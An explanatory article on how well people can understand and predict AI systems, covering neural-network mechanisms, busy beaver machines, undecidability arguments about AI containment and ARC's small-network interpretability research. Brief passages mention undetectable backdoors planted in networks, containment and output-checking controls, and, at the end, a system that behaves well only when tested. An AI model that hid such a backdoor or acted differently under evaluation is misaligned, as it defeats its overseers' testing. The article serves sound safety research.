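# Structural Interpretability and Behavioural Predictability of AI Systems

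## What it means to understand a system's structure and to predict its behaviour

Structural interpretability and behavioural predictability are two measures of how well people know an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Structural interpretability is how well people can understand the way the system turns inputs into outputs when they examine its design, parameters and internal activity. Behavioural predictability is how well people can forecast the system's outputs or actions by any method.

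Engineers use the design of a bridge or a pump to predict how it will behave. This does not work for most current AI systems, because nobody designs the procedures they carry out. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that result. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly, how and why general-purpose models behave as they do "is often difficult to predict, even for developers". Researchers disagree about how much knowing a system's structure would improve predictions, whether feedback and self-modification limit that improvement, and whether making systems easy for people to read makes them less capable or less safe.

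### How a neural network computes, and what people can know about it

A neural network is a large arithmetic expression. Its smallest unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. One common function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones alone. For two inputs x₁ and x₂, the neuron computes ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). Neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous layer as its inputs. Without the nonlinearity any stack of layers would collapse into a single weighted sum, and a single weighted sum cannot compute even "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and otherwise 0. Three neurons can do it, the last of them a plain weighted sum:

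h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

Inputs of 1 and 0 give 1 − 0 = 1. Inputs of 1 and 1 give 2 − 2 = 0.

"Understanding" this network could mean knowing any of four things about it. Its architecture is the layers, connections and update rules that its makers design before training. This one has two inputs, two neurons in the middle and one at the end. Its weights, or parameters, are numbers that training normally sets and that anyone can read. Its mechanism is the procedure it carries out to get from input to output, which here is "count the ones, and cancel the count if there are two". Its behaviour is the list of outputs for the four possible inputs. This network is legible, which means that its makers built it (or, in other cases, trained it) so that people can read the mechanism with little extra work.

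A large language model has the same ingredients, with up to hundreds of billions of weights, and adds an operation called attention. For each word or word fragment in a text, attention computes how relevant the earlier fragments are and mixes information from them into the current one in proportion to their relevance. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next fragment, and a separate program picks one, appends it and runs the network again. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes the model, which only returns probabilities, from the system around it, which picks words, uses tools and acts. Many such systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text, called a chain of thought, is part of the output and need not match the mechanism that produces the answer.

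Engineers know a network's architecture completely because they wrote it, and they have every weight in a file. They can record any intermediate value exactly, change it, and rerun the network to see what happens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi liken them to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will but still did not understand the whole. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the goal of a computation from its algorithm and its physical implementation. In his terms, people know essentially everything about the network's implementation but far less about its algorithm.

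The reason lies in training, which usually starts from random weights, measures the network's error on examples, and repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Nothing in this process requires the network to learn a procedure that a person could follow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that people specify how models learn but not what they learn, and calls the difference between what models do and what people know about how they do it the "interpretability gap".

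Examining a network's weights one by one does little to explain its behaviour. Single neurons are also poor units of explanation, because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for circuits, small sets of connected parts that together perform one task. They test a candidate circuit by ablation, which means disabling a part and observing how the network's behaviour changes. The method they find may be nothing like a person's. Sharkey and colleagues cite image classifiers that rely on an elephant's hide more than its shape, and others that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A classifier that looks for fingers can score very well in-distribution, on inputs like those in its training data, but may fail badly out-of-distribution, on inputs that differ systematically from that data, such as photos of fish in the sea.

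### Kinds of prediction

Anyone who has a model's weights can compute its output for any given input, but this is running the model rather than predicting its behaviour, and it covers only the inputs someone thought to try. Chance also makes prediction harder, since many deployed systems pick their words at random according to the model's probabilities. Uncertainty theory separates epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge would remove, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) applies this distinction to how users perceive AI systems.

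For many purposes the exact output matters less than a rate, such as the share of requests that a model refuses. People usually find this rate with a sampling estimate, which means running the system on many inputs and counting. The alternative is a mechanistic estimate, which means deducing the rate from the weights and architecture without running the system on sample inputs. The XOR network is small enough for this, because its formulas show that it outputs 1 exactly when its inputs add up to 1. If two fair coin flips set the inputs, it must therefore output 1 half the time on average.

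Worst cases are harder to predict. If 10,000 test requests produce no harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence, which would mean about 300,000 harmful answers over a billion requests. Even this estimate assumes that future requests resemble the test ones. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that this assumption is necessary, because two different internal models of the world can fit everything an observer has seen an AI do and still lead to different decisions in a new environment. The paper defines "weak predictability" as the observer being able to rule out at least one of the AI's possible decisions in that environment, and "strong predictability" as being able to rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the decision ruled out is the dangerous one.

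An observer can also forecast where a process will end without being able to forecast its steps. The standard example is a chess engine. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, knew all of its code because they had written it, yet they could not intuit its moves in advance. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, explains why with an argument named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Anyone who knew where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves, so a weaker player cannot know them without a machine. One reader objected that a person could work through all of the program's calculations on paper. This is true in principle, but it amounts to running the program by hand, which would take far longer than the game.

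The same weaker player can be nearly certain that Deep Blue will win. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what such a belief about Kasparov contains, given that he would guess the same next move for Kasparov as for a lesser grandmaster. He answered that it concentrates probability on the final positions in which Kasparov has won. That is a vast class of positions, but a game can still prove the belief wrong. To hold it, Yudkowsky had to know what Kasparov was aiming at and that he was good enough to get there, but he didn't need a model of the moves.

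Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue to show that predicting a player's moves is different from predicting the game's outcome. RandomBlue draws each move at random from the probabilities that an observer assigns to Deep Blue's next move. The observer's move forecasts for the two players are therefore identical, but the observer expects their games to end very differently, because Deep Blue's unexpected moves hurt its opponent and RandomBlue's are probably blunders. This reasoning fails in games so simple that the observer already knows perfect play, such as noughts and crosses. It also depends heavily on knowing the player's goal. Deep Blue's programmers wrote the criterion it used to choose moves, but whatever fills that role in a language model comes from training, so predicting outcomes this way is harder to justify for language models.

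### Neither property implies the other

Everyday objects fill all four combinations of known or unknown structure with predictable or unpredictable behaviour.

| | Behaviour predictable | Behaviour not predictable |
|---|---|---|
| **Structure understood** | A thermostat, which holds a room at 20°C | A pinball machine, whose ball follows known laws of motion |
| **Structure not understood** | A refrigerator, for an owner who knows no thermodynamics | A social media feed, for the people who scroll through it |

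Whether a system is predictable depends on what someone wants to predict. AI Impacts, a research group, calculates that uncertainty about the position of a ball in a pinball machine grows about fivefold with every bounce off a disk. Even if the position were measured to within the size of an atom, the finest measurement possible, the error would be as large as the disks after 12 bounces. Yet one commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that the ball will almost certainly end up in the hole at the bottom. Another commenter gave the example of a thermostat, where the temperature is easy to forecast but the moments when the heating switches on are not.

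How well a system is understood also depends on the person. A repairer understands how a refrigerator works, and a feed's engineers know more about its ranking rules than its users do. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) tested when ordinary users can predict what an algorithm will do. They showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, told them nothing about the algorithm, and asked which of two new posts it would rank higher. People did best when the algorithm tracked a concept they already knew, when that concept was a single idea, and when the algorithm applied it much as they would. If any of these conditions failed, accuracy fell to near chance, even for an algorithm that simply counted terms. When all of them held, even algorithms that ran on large language models were predictable.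 The experiment is good evidence that a complex mechanism need not make behaviour hard to predict. However, it tested only ordinary posts, and a user who predicts those well may have no idea what the same algorithm would do with a post written to fool it.

### Whether an explanation has to be true

Realists about explanation hold that an account of how a network works must describe the mechanism the network really uses, and that predicting the network's outputs correctly is not enough. Instrumentalists hold that an explanation is adequate if it predicts correctly, though many would add that it should also help people control the system.

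Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the realist view of mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal mechanisms of neural networks. They call an explanation that only reproduces a network's outputs "behaviourally faithful", and they ask for one whose intermediate steps match the network's own.

However, more than one such explanation may fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then enumerated its circuits. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced the behaviour perfectly on their own, and on average about 536 ways of reading each circuit as a set of logic gates. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where either might be implemented. Both fitted perfectly, in 159 placements altogether. As they widened the hidden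 layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. These are toy networks, and nobody can count every circuit in a large one, but the last few layers of a bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

If thousands of explanations all give the right answer, an instrumentalist can accept any of them. That seems fair for XOR, which has only four cases, but much less so for a language model, whose possible inputs nobody can list. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that explanations which fit the observed data equally well can diverge arbitrarily on new data. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish, and it collects similar cases in which interpretability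 methods seemed to explain networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The paper favours the instrumentalist view and recommends stating which questions an explanation should answer, checking whether the evidence supports one explanation or many, and comparing the result with a random network. These steps also help realists, who need evidence that singles out the true algorithm.

In practice, much of the field now asks for both structural understanding and behavioural prediction. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as control. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) treats predicting unnoticed failures as the strongest test of a claimed mechanism. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025)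 opens with the question "When do we understand a system?" and proposes measuring progress partly by forecasts on new inputs.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the contrast between mechanistic and behavioural research as misleading. Researchers learn from behaviour what there is to explain. They then use odd results in edge cases and patterns of failure to narrow down the procedures that could be at work, and every ablation ends with observing what the system does. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one true set of parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without deciding which of these is the real level, and on this view the right way to divide up a network likewise depends on what someone wants to explain or change.

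The fish classifier shows how the two kinds of work combine. A researcher who suspects that it relies on fingers can test it on a fish in open water and can also disable the parts that respond to fingers. If the suspicion is right, the classifier should fail to recognise the fish in open water, and disabling those parts should make it start to fail on fish in fishermen's hands too.

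## Short programs whose every rule is known

Researchers have to guess at the fish classifier's mechanism and then test the guess. Some programs need no guessing, because their complete rules fit in a small table. These programs also involve no chance, so they show how far behaviour can be predicted from structure alone.

### The five-state champion

The programs are Turing machines, which Alan Turing devised in 1936 as a mathematical model of computation. A Turing machine works on an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step it is in one of a few states and reads one cell. It then looks up its state and the symbol it read in a table of rules, which gives the symbol to write, whether to move one cell left or right, and the state to enter next. If the table has no entry for that state and symbol, the machine halts. For every ordinary computer program, there is a Turing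 machine that can do the same computation, given enough time.

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long a machine with a given number of states can run before it halts, if it starts on a tape of zeros. The machines that run longest are known as busy beavers. With one, two, three and four states the record is 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps. With five it is 47,176,870, and this machine holds it:

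| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A (start) | write 1, right, go to B | write 1, left, go to C |
| B | write 1, right, go to C | write 1, right, go to B |
| C | write 1, right, go to D | write 0, left, go to E |
| D | write 1, left, go to A | write 1, left, go to D |
| E | halt | write 0, left, go to A |

The first four steps write four 1s and return the machine to state A. Anyone could continue by hand, but at one step a second, reaching the end would take about eighteen months. It isn't obvious from the table that the machine will ever stop.

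Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this machine in 1989, and they learned that it halts by simulating it. A better description came four years later. As the science writer Brubaker, in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, recounts, the mathematician Pascal Michel proved that the whole table amounts to a short rule about one number, x, which starts at 0:

if x = 3k, replace it with 5k + 6

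if x = 3k + 1, replace it with 5k + 9

if x = 3k + 2, halt

Since 0 is 3 × 0, the next value is 6. Since 6 is 3 × 2, the next is 16. Since 16 is 3 × 5 + 1, the next is 34. The full run is 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366, 12,284. The last value is 3 × 4,094 + 2, so the machine halts.

Michel's rule greatly improves our understanding of the machine by replacing 47 million steps with fifteen divisions by 3, and its proof gives the number of machine steps that each division represents. But someone who knows the rule still has to work through the values to find out where they end, and a statistical estimate would have misled them. A run ends when a value leaves a remainder of 2, as a third of all numbers do. If the remainders were random, a run would last about three values on average, and only about 1 in 290 would get past fourteen. This machine is famous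 because people searched an enormous number of machines for the longest run, and such a search finds the cases that averages predict worst.

Proving that no other five-state machine runs longer and then halts required predicting the behaviour of all of them. An online collaboration of mostly amateur researchers finished the proof in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof and its verification with Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. There are about 16.7 trillion possible tables, but many differ only in the names of their states or in rules that the machine never reaches. Without those duplicates, 181,385,789 machines remain.

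The machines that halt are easy, because a computer can run them to the end. Running a machine cannot show that it never halts, so the collaboration had to deduce this from the rules. A machine's configuration is its tape, its position on the tape and its current state. The main technique was to look for a set of configurations that includes the starting configuration but no halting one, and that no step can leave. A machine with such a set runs forever. Programs found these sets for almost every machine, but thirteen needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, too many to simulate one by one. Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value.

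### Antihydra

The method runs into difficulty with a six-state machine called Antihydra, which members of the same community identified in June 2024. Its table has only two more entries than the champion's, and its behaviour also reduces to arithmetic. A number x starts at 8. If x is even, the next value is 3x/2, and if x is odd, it is (3x − 1)/2. A counter starts at 0, rises by 2 for every even value and falls by 1 for every odd one. The machine halts if the counter ever reaches −1, which would require more than twice as many odd values as even ones. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, and those six values bring the counter to 9.

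The odd and even values look like coin flips. Treating them as coin flips makes it possible to calculate the chance of halting. Let r be the chance that the counter ever drops one below its present level. Half the time it drops at once. The other half it rises by 2 and then has to drop three levels, so r = ½ + ½r³. The only solution between 0 and 1 is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. A counter at n must drop n + 1 levels to reach −1, and the chance of that is rⁿ⁺¹. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* page, simulations have covered 2³⁸ values, about 275 billion, and the counter has passed 2³⁷. If the values behave like coin flips, the chance that Antihydra ever halts has more than 28 billion zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

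This is still not a proof, because the values are not random. Each follows exactly from the last, and the starting value is exactly 8, so there is none of the measurement error that spoils forecasts of a pinball. Mathematicians call a claim that rests on this kind of probabilistic argument "probviously" true, John Conway's blend of "probabilistic" and "obvious". Blanchard and colleagues warn that a bad probabilistic model can give a 100 per cent chance of halting to a machine that provably never halts.

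Antihydra resembles the Collatz conjecture, a 1937 problem about a similar rule (halve even numbers, and triple odd ones and add 1). ProofAtlas, a site where AI agents work on mathematics, lists the full conjecture as open. A proof of either would not automatically settle the other, but Brubaker thinks the techniques would probably carry over.

Antihydra remains unsolved. On 30 October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* page listed 608 undecided six-state machines, counting equivalent machines once. The count had been 964 in early September, and the community's newsletter, BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), attributes much of September's progress to AI solvers. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the six-state value, though the prediction is partly a joke in honour of Brady's.

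### What no program can decide about all programs

Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts on that input. Determining this is called the halting problem. Suppose a program H could always do it correctly. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of a program P and uses H to check whether P halts when given its own text. If H outputs "halts", D loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D halts. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong about D. Therefore, no program can do what H was supposed to do.

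Therefore, no program can compute the busy beaver record for every number of states. If one could, people could test whether any n-state machine halts by running it for the record number of steps. A machine still running after that would never stop.

Rice's theorem extends the result from halting to every property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. For example, if a checker could tell whether any given program answers "yes" to at least one input, we could use it to tell whether a machine M halts on an input i. We would write a new program that ignores its own input, runs M on i, and then answers "yes". This program answers "yes" to every input if M halts on i, and otherwise never answers. Checking it would therefore tell us whether M halts on i, which no program can determine in general. A similar construction works for any other such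 property. The theorem covers only what a program computes, so properties of its text, such as the number of states in its table, remain easy to check.

People have to work through the champion's fifteen values one at a time because nobody knows a quicker way. Neither Turing's theorem nor Rice's explains this, since the champion halts and running it answers the question. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome with much less work than running it. Unlike the two theorems, his claim that most systems with complex behaviour are irreducible is a conjecture, and for any one system somebody would have to prove separately that no shortcut exists.

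The busy beavers give some reason to be cautious about calling a system irreducible. Before Michel found his rule, someone who had only the champion's table might well have thought it irreducible. Even Antihydra allows a partial shortcut. The mathematician Greg Kuperberg wrote a program that uses fast multiplication to jump millions of values ahead in Antihydra's sequence, in far less time than the obvious calculation takes. The program does not settle whether Antihydra halts.

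### Whether the theorems apply to AI

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues use the halting problem to argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021) that nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligent AI. A program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine and does something harmful if that machine halts is harmful exactly when the machine halts. A checker that could decide whether any given program will harm humans would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. To apply this to AI, they assume that a superintelligent system must be able to simulate every Turing machine.

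The proof is correct, but it concerns a checker that has to be right about every program. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who is deeply pessimistic about controlling AI, points out in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that Alfonseca and colleagues establish their result "only for arbitrary programs". The assumption about simulation does not extend the result to individual programs. A laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, and people can still prove that one program on it adds correctly.

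A safety checker also doesn't have to give a definite answer every time. The busy beaver researchers' tools return "halts", "never halts" or "unknown", and the halting problem doesn't prevent such a tool from being right whenever it gives a definite answer. A checker that blocked every program it could not prove harmless would still protect people, though it would fail the definition of containment in Alfonseca and colleagues' paper, which requires harmless programs to run. Its drawback is the number of useful programs it would block, and on this point Alfonseca and colleagues have a stronger argument. They note that formal verification, the practice of proving programs correct, works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. A system meant to help with epidemics or climate change could hardly be so restricted.

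Asking about a single program also doesn't guarantee an answer, as Antihydra shows. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, a 1742 claim about prime numbers, is false. Predicting whether it halts is exactly as hard as settling the conjecture. Another machine, with 748 states, searches for a contradiction in a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If the axioms are consistent, the machine will run forever, but nobody can prove from those axioms that it will.

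Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unpredictability of AI* that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than humans, even if its final goals are known. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, his argument draws on Rice's theorem, computational irreducibility and Vinge's principle, here the idea that people may have to approve an advanced agent's design without knowing every decision it will make. The conclusion is plausible for specific actions, but it does not rule out forecasts of rates or final outcomes, or a proof that the system will never take one particular action. Safety usually depends on such forecasts and proofs.

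Today's neural networks also differ from arbitrary programs in that one pass through a network takes a fixed number of operations, so it always halts. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that if the input has a fixed length of L bits, someone could in principle check all 2ᴸ inputs. Any question about the network's outputs that a program can check case by case is therefore decidable. But even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, or about 10²³⁶, which is far too many to check in practice.

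Methods that use the network's structure do better than trying every input. Each ReLU neuron is either off, with an output of zero, or on. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is a weighted sum, which a computer can check quickly. The XOR network has two ReLU neurons and so at most four patterns, but a network with 300 could have up to 2³⁰⁰. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A computer can quickly confirm a counterexample, but every known method for finding one takes exponentially long in the worst case. As with halting, the result concerns the hardest networks, and a particular network may be much easier to verify.

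Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build systems with guarantees from the start instead of trying to prove things about whatever training produces. If a model always halts, a second program can check each output and replace any that it rejects with a harmless default. A language model might never produce the marker that ends its text, so developers impose a maximum length. If they run the model in a loop as an agent, the loop needs a limit too. Melo and colleagues accept that guaranteed halting makes safety decidable but doesn't make the system safe. The second program can also make mistakes, and if it checks only one output at a time, it can miss harm that builds up over many.

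Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, is pessimistic about predicting what large neural networks will do, and his argument uses no theorem about computability. He imagines a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, people know only that those 120 answers are right. A pocket calculator deserves more trust because it follows a method that people can prove correct for every pair of numbers. Worden argues that a large neural network is like the table, because the only complete theory of the network is the list of its weights, and the only way to get a prediction from that list is to run the network.

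He is right about what tests alone can establish. But he also claims that no simpler theory of a large network is possible, which would mean that all such networks are irreducible, and he does not prove this. The champion's table also looks like a list of unrelated facts, yet Michel found a three-line rule in it. Some networks may contain nothing similar. Cryptographers have shown, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, that a developer can hide a backdoor in some kinds of network so well that no practical test will find it, even though anyone can read every weight.

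## A network of 432 parameters that resists full explanation

Researchers can most easily check whether training leaves a short rule in a network's weights when the network is small enough to print in full. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tries to use AI systems' weights to predict their behaviour, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. The networks ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers and give the position of the second-largest. Nobody deliberately hid anything in these networks, yet the largest one that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters.

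### A network small enough to work by hand

The second-largest networks are recurrent, which means that they read one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. Between steps they keep a hidden state h, a list with one value for each of their d neurons. For a list of n numbers, x₀ to xₙ₋₁, the computation is:

h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_hh hₜ + W_hi xₜ)

outputs = W_oh hₙ

W_hi holds d weights that bring in the new number, W_hh holds d² weights that mix the old state into the new one, and W_oh holds nd weights that turn the final state into one output per position. The network's answer is the position with the highest output. With two neurons (d = 2) and a list of two numbers (n = 2), the network has 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 weights.

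ARC's researchers built one such network by hand. Its two neurons, a and b, start at 0, and each number x updates them both at once:

new a = ReLU(x − a + b)

new b = ReLU(−x + a − b)

At the end, the output for the first position is a − b and the output for the second is b − a.

| Input | State after first number | State after second number | Outputs | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 | a = 3, b = 0 | a = 2, b = 0 | 2, −2 | First position |
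| 5, 3 | a = 5, b = 0 | a = 0, b = 2 | −2, 2 | Second position |

Both answers are right, because the second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. It is also easy to prove that the network is right for every pair of different numbers. After the first number, a − b equals x₀, whether x₀ is positive or negative. After the second number, a is ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and b is ReLU(x₀ − x₁), so the output for the first position is x₁ − x₀, which is positive exactly when the first number is smaller.

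Training produced a 10-parameter network with the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but with less even values. It gets about 1 pair in 13,000 wrong, a rate ARC deduced from the weights. If each pair is a point on a plane, the ReLUs divide the plane into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within a wedge, the difference between the two outputs is px₀ − qx₁, where p and q are positive numbers that depend on the wedge. A perfect network would switch answers along the line x₀ = x₁. Four wedges lie entirely on one side of that line, and in each of them, comparing p and q is enough to show that the answer is always right.

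The other two wedges straddle the line. There p and q differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so the network switches answers along a very slightly tilted line. The pairs it gets wrong lie in two slivers between the tilted line and the correct one, with a combined angle of about 1/2,048 of a radian. ARC draws the numbers from a standard bell curve, which makes every direction on the plane equally likely. The error rate is therefore that angle divided by the 2π radians in a full circle, or about 1 in 13,000, very close to what ARC measured by running the network.

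### How ARC scores an explanation

For ARC, explaining why a network performs well means producing a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs. Some of these estimates are crude, such as a guess, made before any analysis, that a network choosing between ten positions is right 10 per cent of the time. ARC therefore scores estimates in two ways.

One way to judge an estimate of a network's accuracy is to compare its squared error with that of sampling for the same amount of computation. If the true accuracy is p, the average squared error of an estimate from N random inputs is p(1 − p)/N. The 432-parameter network is right 95.3 per cent of the time, so a sample of 1,000 lists typically gives its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. Each list takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a deduction that uses 3 million multiplications has to be at least as accurate as that sample. A single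 estimate could be close by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered networks. The wedge argument does very well by this measure, because it took only a handful of operations and sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to match its accuracy.

The other score, surprise accounting, measures in bits how much coincidence an explanation leaves. A fact that had a 1 in 2 chance of being true counts as one bit, and a fact that had a 1 in 2,048 chance counts as 11. The total is the surprise in the explanation itself plus the surprise that remains once the explanation is known.

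ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) illustrates this with a logic circuit that has eight inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin flip, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Specifying that the last gate is an OR takes one bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so the total falls to 1 + 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 107 bits. One half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the other half, so the OR of the two is always TRUE. An explanation that establishes this takes 23 bits in all and leaves no surprise in the outputs.

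ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. For the trained 10-parameter network, the explanation's total surprise is about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for the comparisons in the four easy wedges, and 22 for the two near-equalities in the others. ARC thinks training plausibly had to apply about that much selection, but has not measured it.

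### Where the explanation runs out

Checking wedges one by one does not work for much longer lists. Each extra number adds a step whose ReLUs can divide the existing regions again, so the number of regions grows exponentially. The 432-parameter network applies 16 neurons ten times, giving 160 ReLUs and up to 2¹⁶⁰ on/off patterns. Most of these patterns can never occur, but ARC still regards checking the regions one by one as hopeless. It would take far more computation than sampling. It would also use more bits of surprise than the weights contain, so the explanation would be longer than the network.

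The 32-parameter network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC found approximate symmetries in it, which reduced the number of separate checks. The resulting estimates roughly match those from sampling, though ARC is less sure that they amount to full understanding. The researchers also used the analysis to build an improved version by hand that is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

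For the 432-parameter network, which reads ten numbers, ARC looked instead at what individual neurons compute. Neurons 2 and 4 hardly depend on the others, and they approximately follow these rules:

new n₂ = n₂ + n₄

new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

Neurons 2 and 4 together track the largest number so far. Neuron 2 stores the maximum before the latest number, and neuron 4 stores how far the latest number exceeds that maximum. If the list begins 2, 5, 3, the values of n₂ and n₄ are 0 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 5 and 0. Their sums are 2, 5 and 5.

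Neuron 7 uses these two to compute how far the latest number is below the maximum. Neuron 6 does the same with a maximum that leaves out the second-latest number, and neuron 1 with a maximum that leaves out the third-latest. These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful because leaving out the largest number gives the second-largest (if it is positive), while leaving out any other number leaves the maximum unchanged. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99 per cent of the time.

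That network needs 22 neurons, however, so the trained one, which has only 16, cannot be using the same design throughout. Most of its other 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC could not interpret. The descriptions of the five decoded neurons are also approximations, and their errors grow as the neurons become more complex. ARC's researchers therefore know a good way to do the task and know that the trained network uses part of it, but they cannot deduce why the network is right 95.3 per cent of the time rather than 90 or 99. When they published AlgZoo, they had no mechanistic estimate that matched sampling. They made finding one a public challenge and wrote that they would consider success a major research breakthrough.

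### Proofs and best guesses

In an earlier paper, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and colleagues tried to use their understanding of a network to prove how accurate it was. They trained a small transformer, the attention-based type of network behind language models, to find the largest of several numbers, then proved several lower bounds on its accuracy. By ARC's account, the longest proof checked every possible input and gave the tightest bound, while the shortest established only that the accuracy was at least 0 per cent. The useful proofs in between were shorter than the brute-force proof because they relied on understanding the mechanism.

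The bounds became looser as the proofs became shorter. A proof must account for every way parts of the network might interact, including accidental interactions unrelated to the task. Each interaction adds an error term, for which the proof must assume the worst case. ARC, which supported the project, concluded that provable guarantees are not a realistic goal for large networks.

ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, a best guess made by assuming that parts of a network are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. The coin-flip argument that Antihydra never halts has the same form. On the same transformer, ARC's heuristic estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. But a heuristic explanation can be wrong, because it leaves out any connection that nobody has noticed, including harmful ones that a proof would have to allow for.

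### Why deduction might beat sampling on rare behaviour

Sampling already measures the accuracy of a small network with little compute. ARC wants to replace sampling because it works poorly for rare events, such as a catastrophic action that a model takes once in a billion uses.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a three-part example of what knowing a system's structure could add. In the example, a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds on one in a million inputs. The chance of catastrophe is therefore 10⁻¹⁸. Observing one directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knew the structure could measure the three conditions separately with about 3 million. This estimate is correct only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

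ARC's general conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that understanding a network's structure never leaves an estimator worse off than sampling. For every architecture, it holds, there is a mechanistic method that takes a network's weights and a suitable explanation, roughly no longer than the weights, and meets this standard for any N:

running time: about the time of N runs of the network

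average squared error: at most (variance of the network's output) ÷ N

Sampling would achieve this error with N runs. As stated, the conjecture has a loophole, since the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closes this loophole by requiring a single explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but ARC researcher Michael Winer gives a working rule in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose that a network outputs 0 or 1 for each of 1,024 possible inputs, that a rough analysis predicts an average of 0, and that the first 100 inputs tried all give 1. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would change the prediction only for the 100 inputs tried, giving an average of 100/1,024, or about 0.1, until someone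 found a structural reason for the pattern. This is a sensible precaution with a system that might behave well only when it is being tested, though it seems perverse for an ordinary network.

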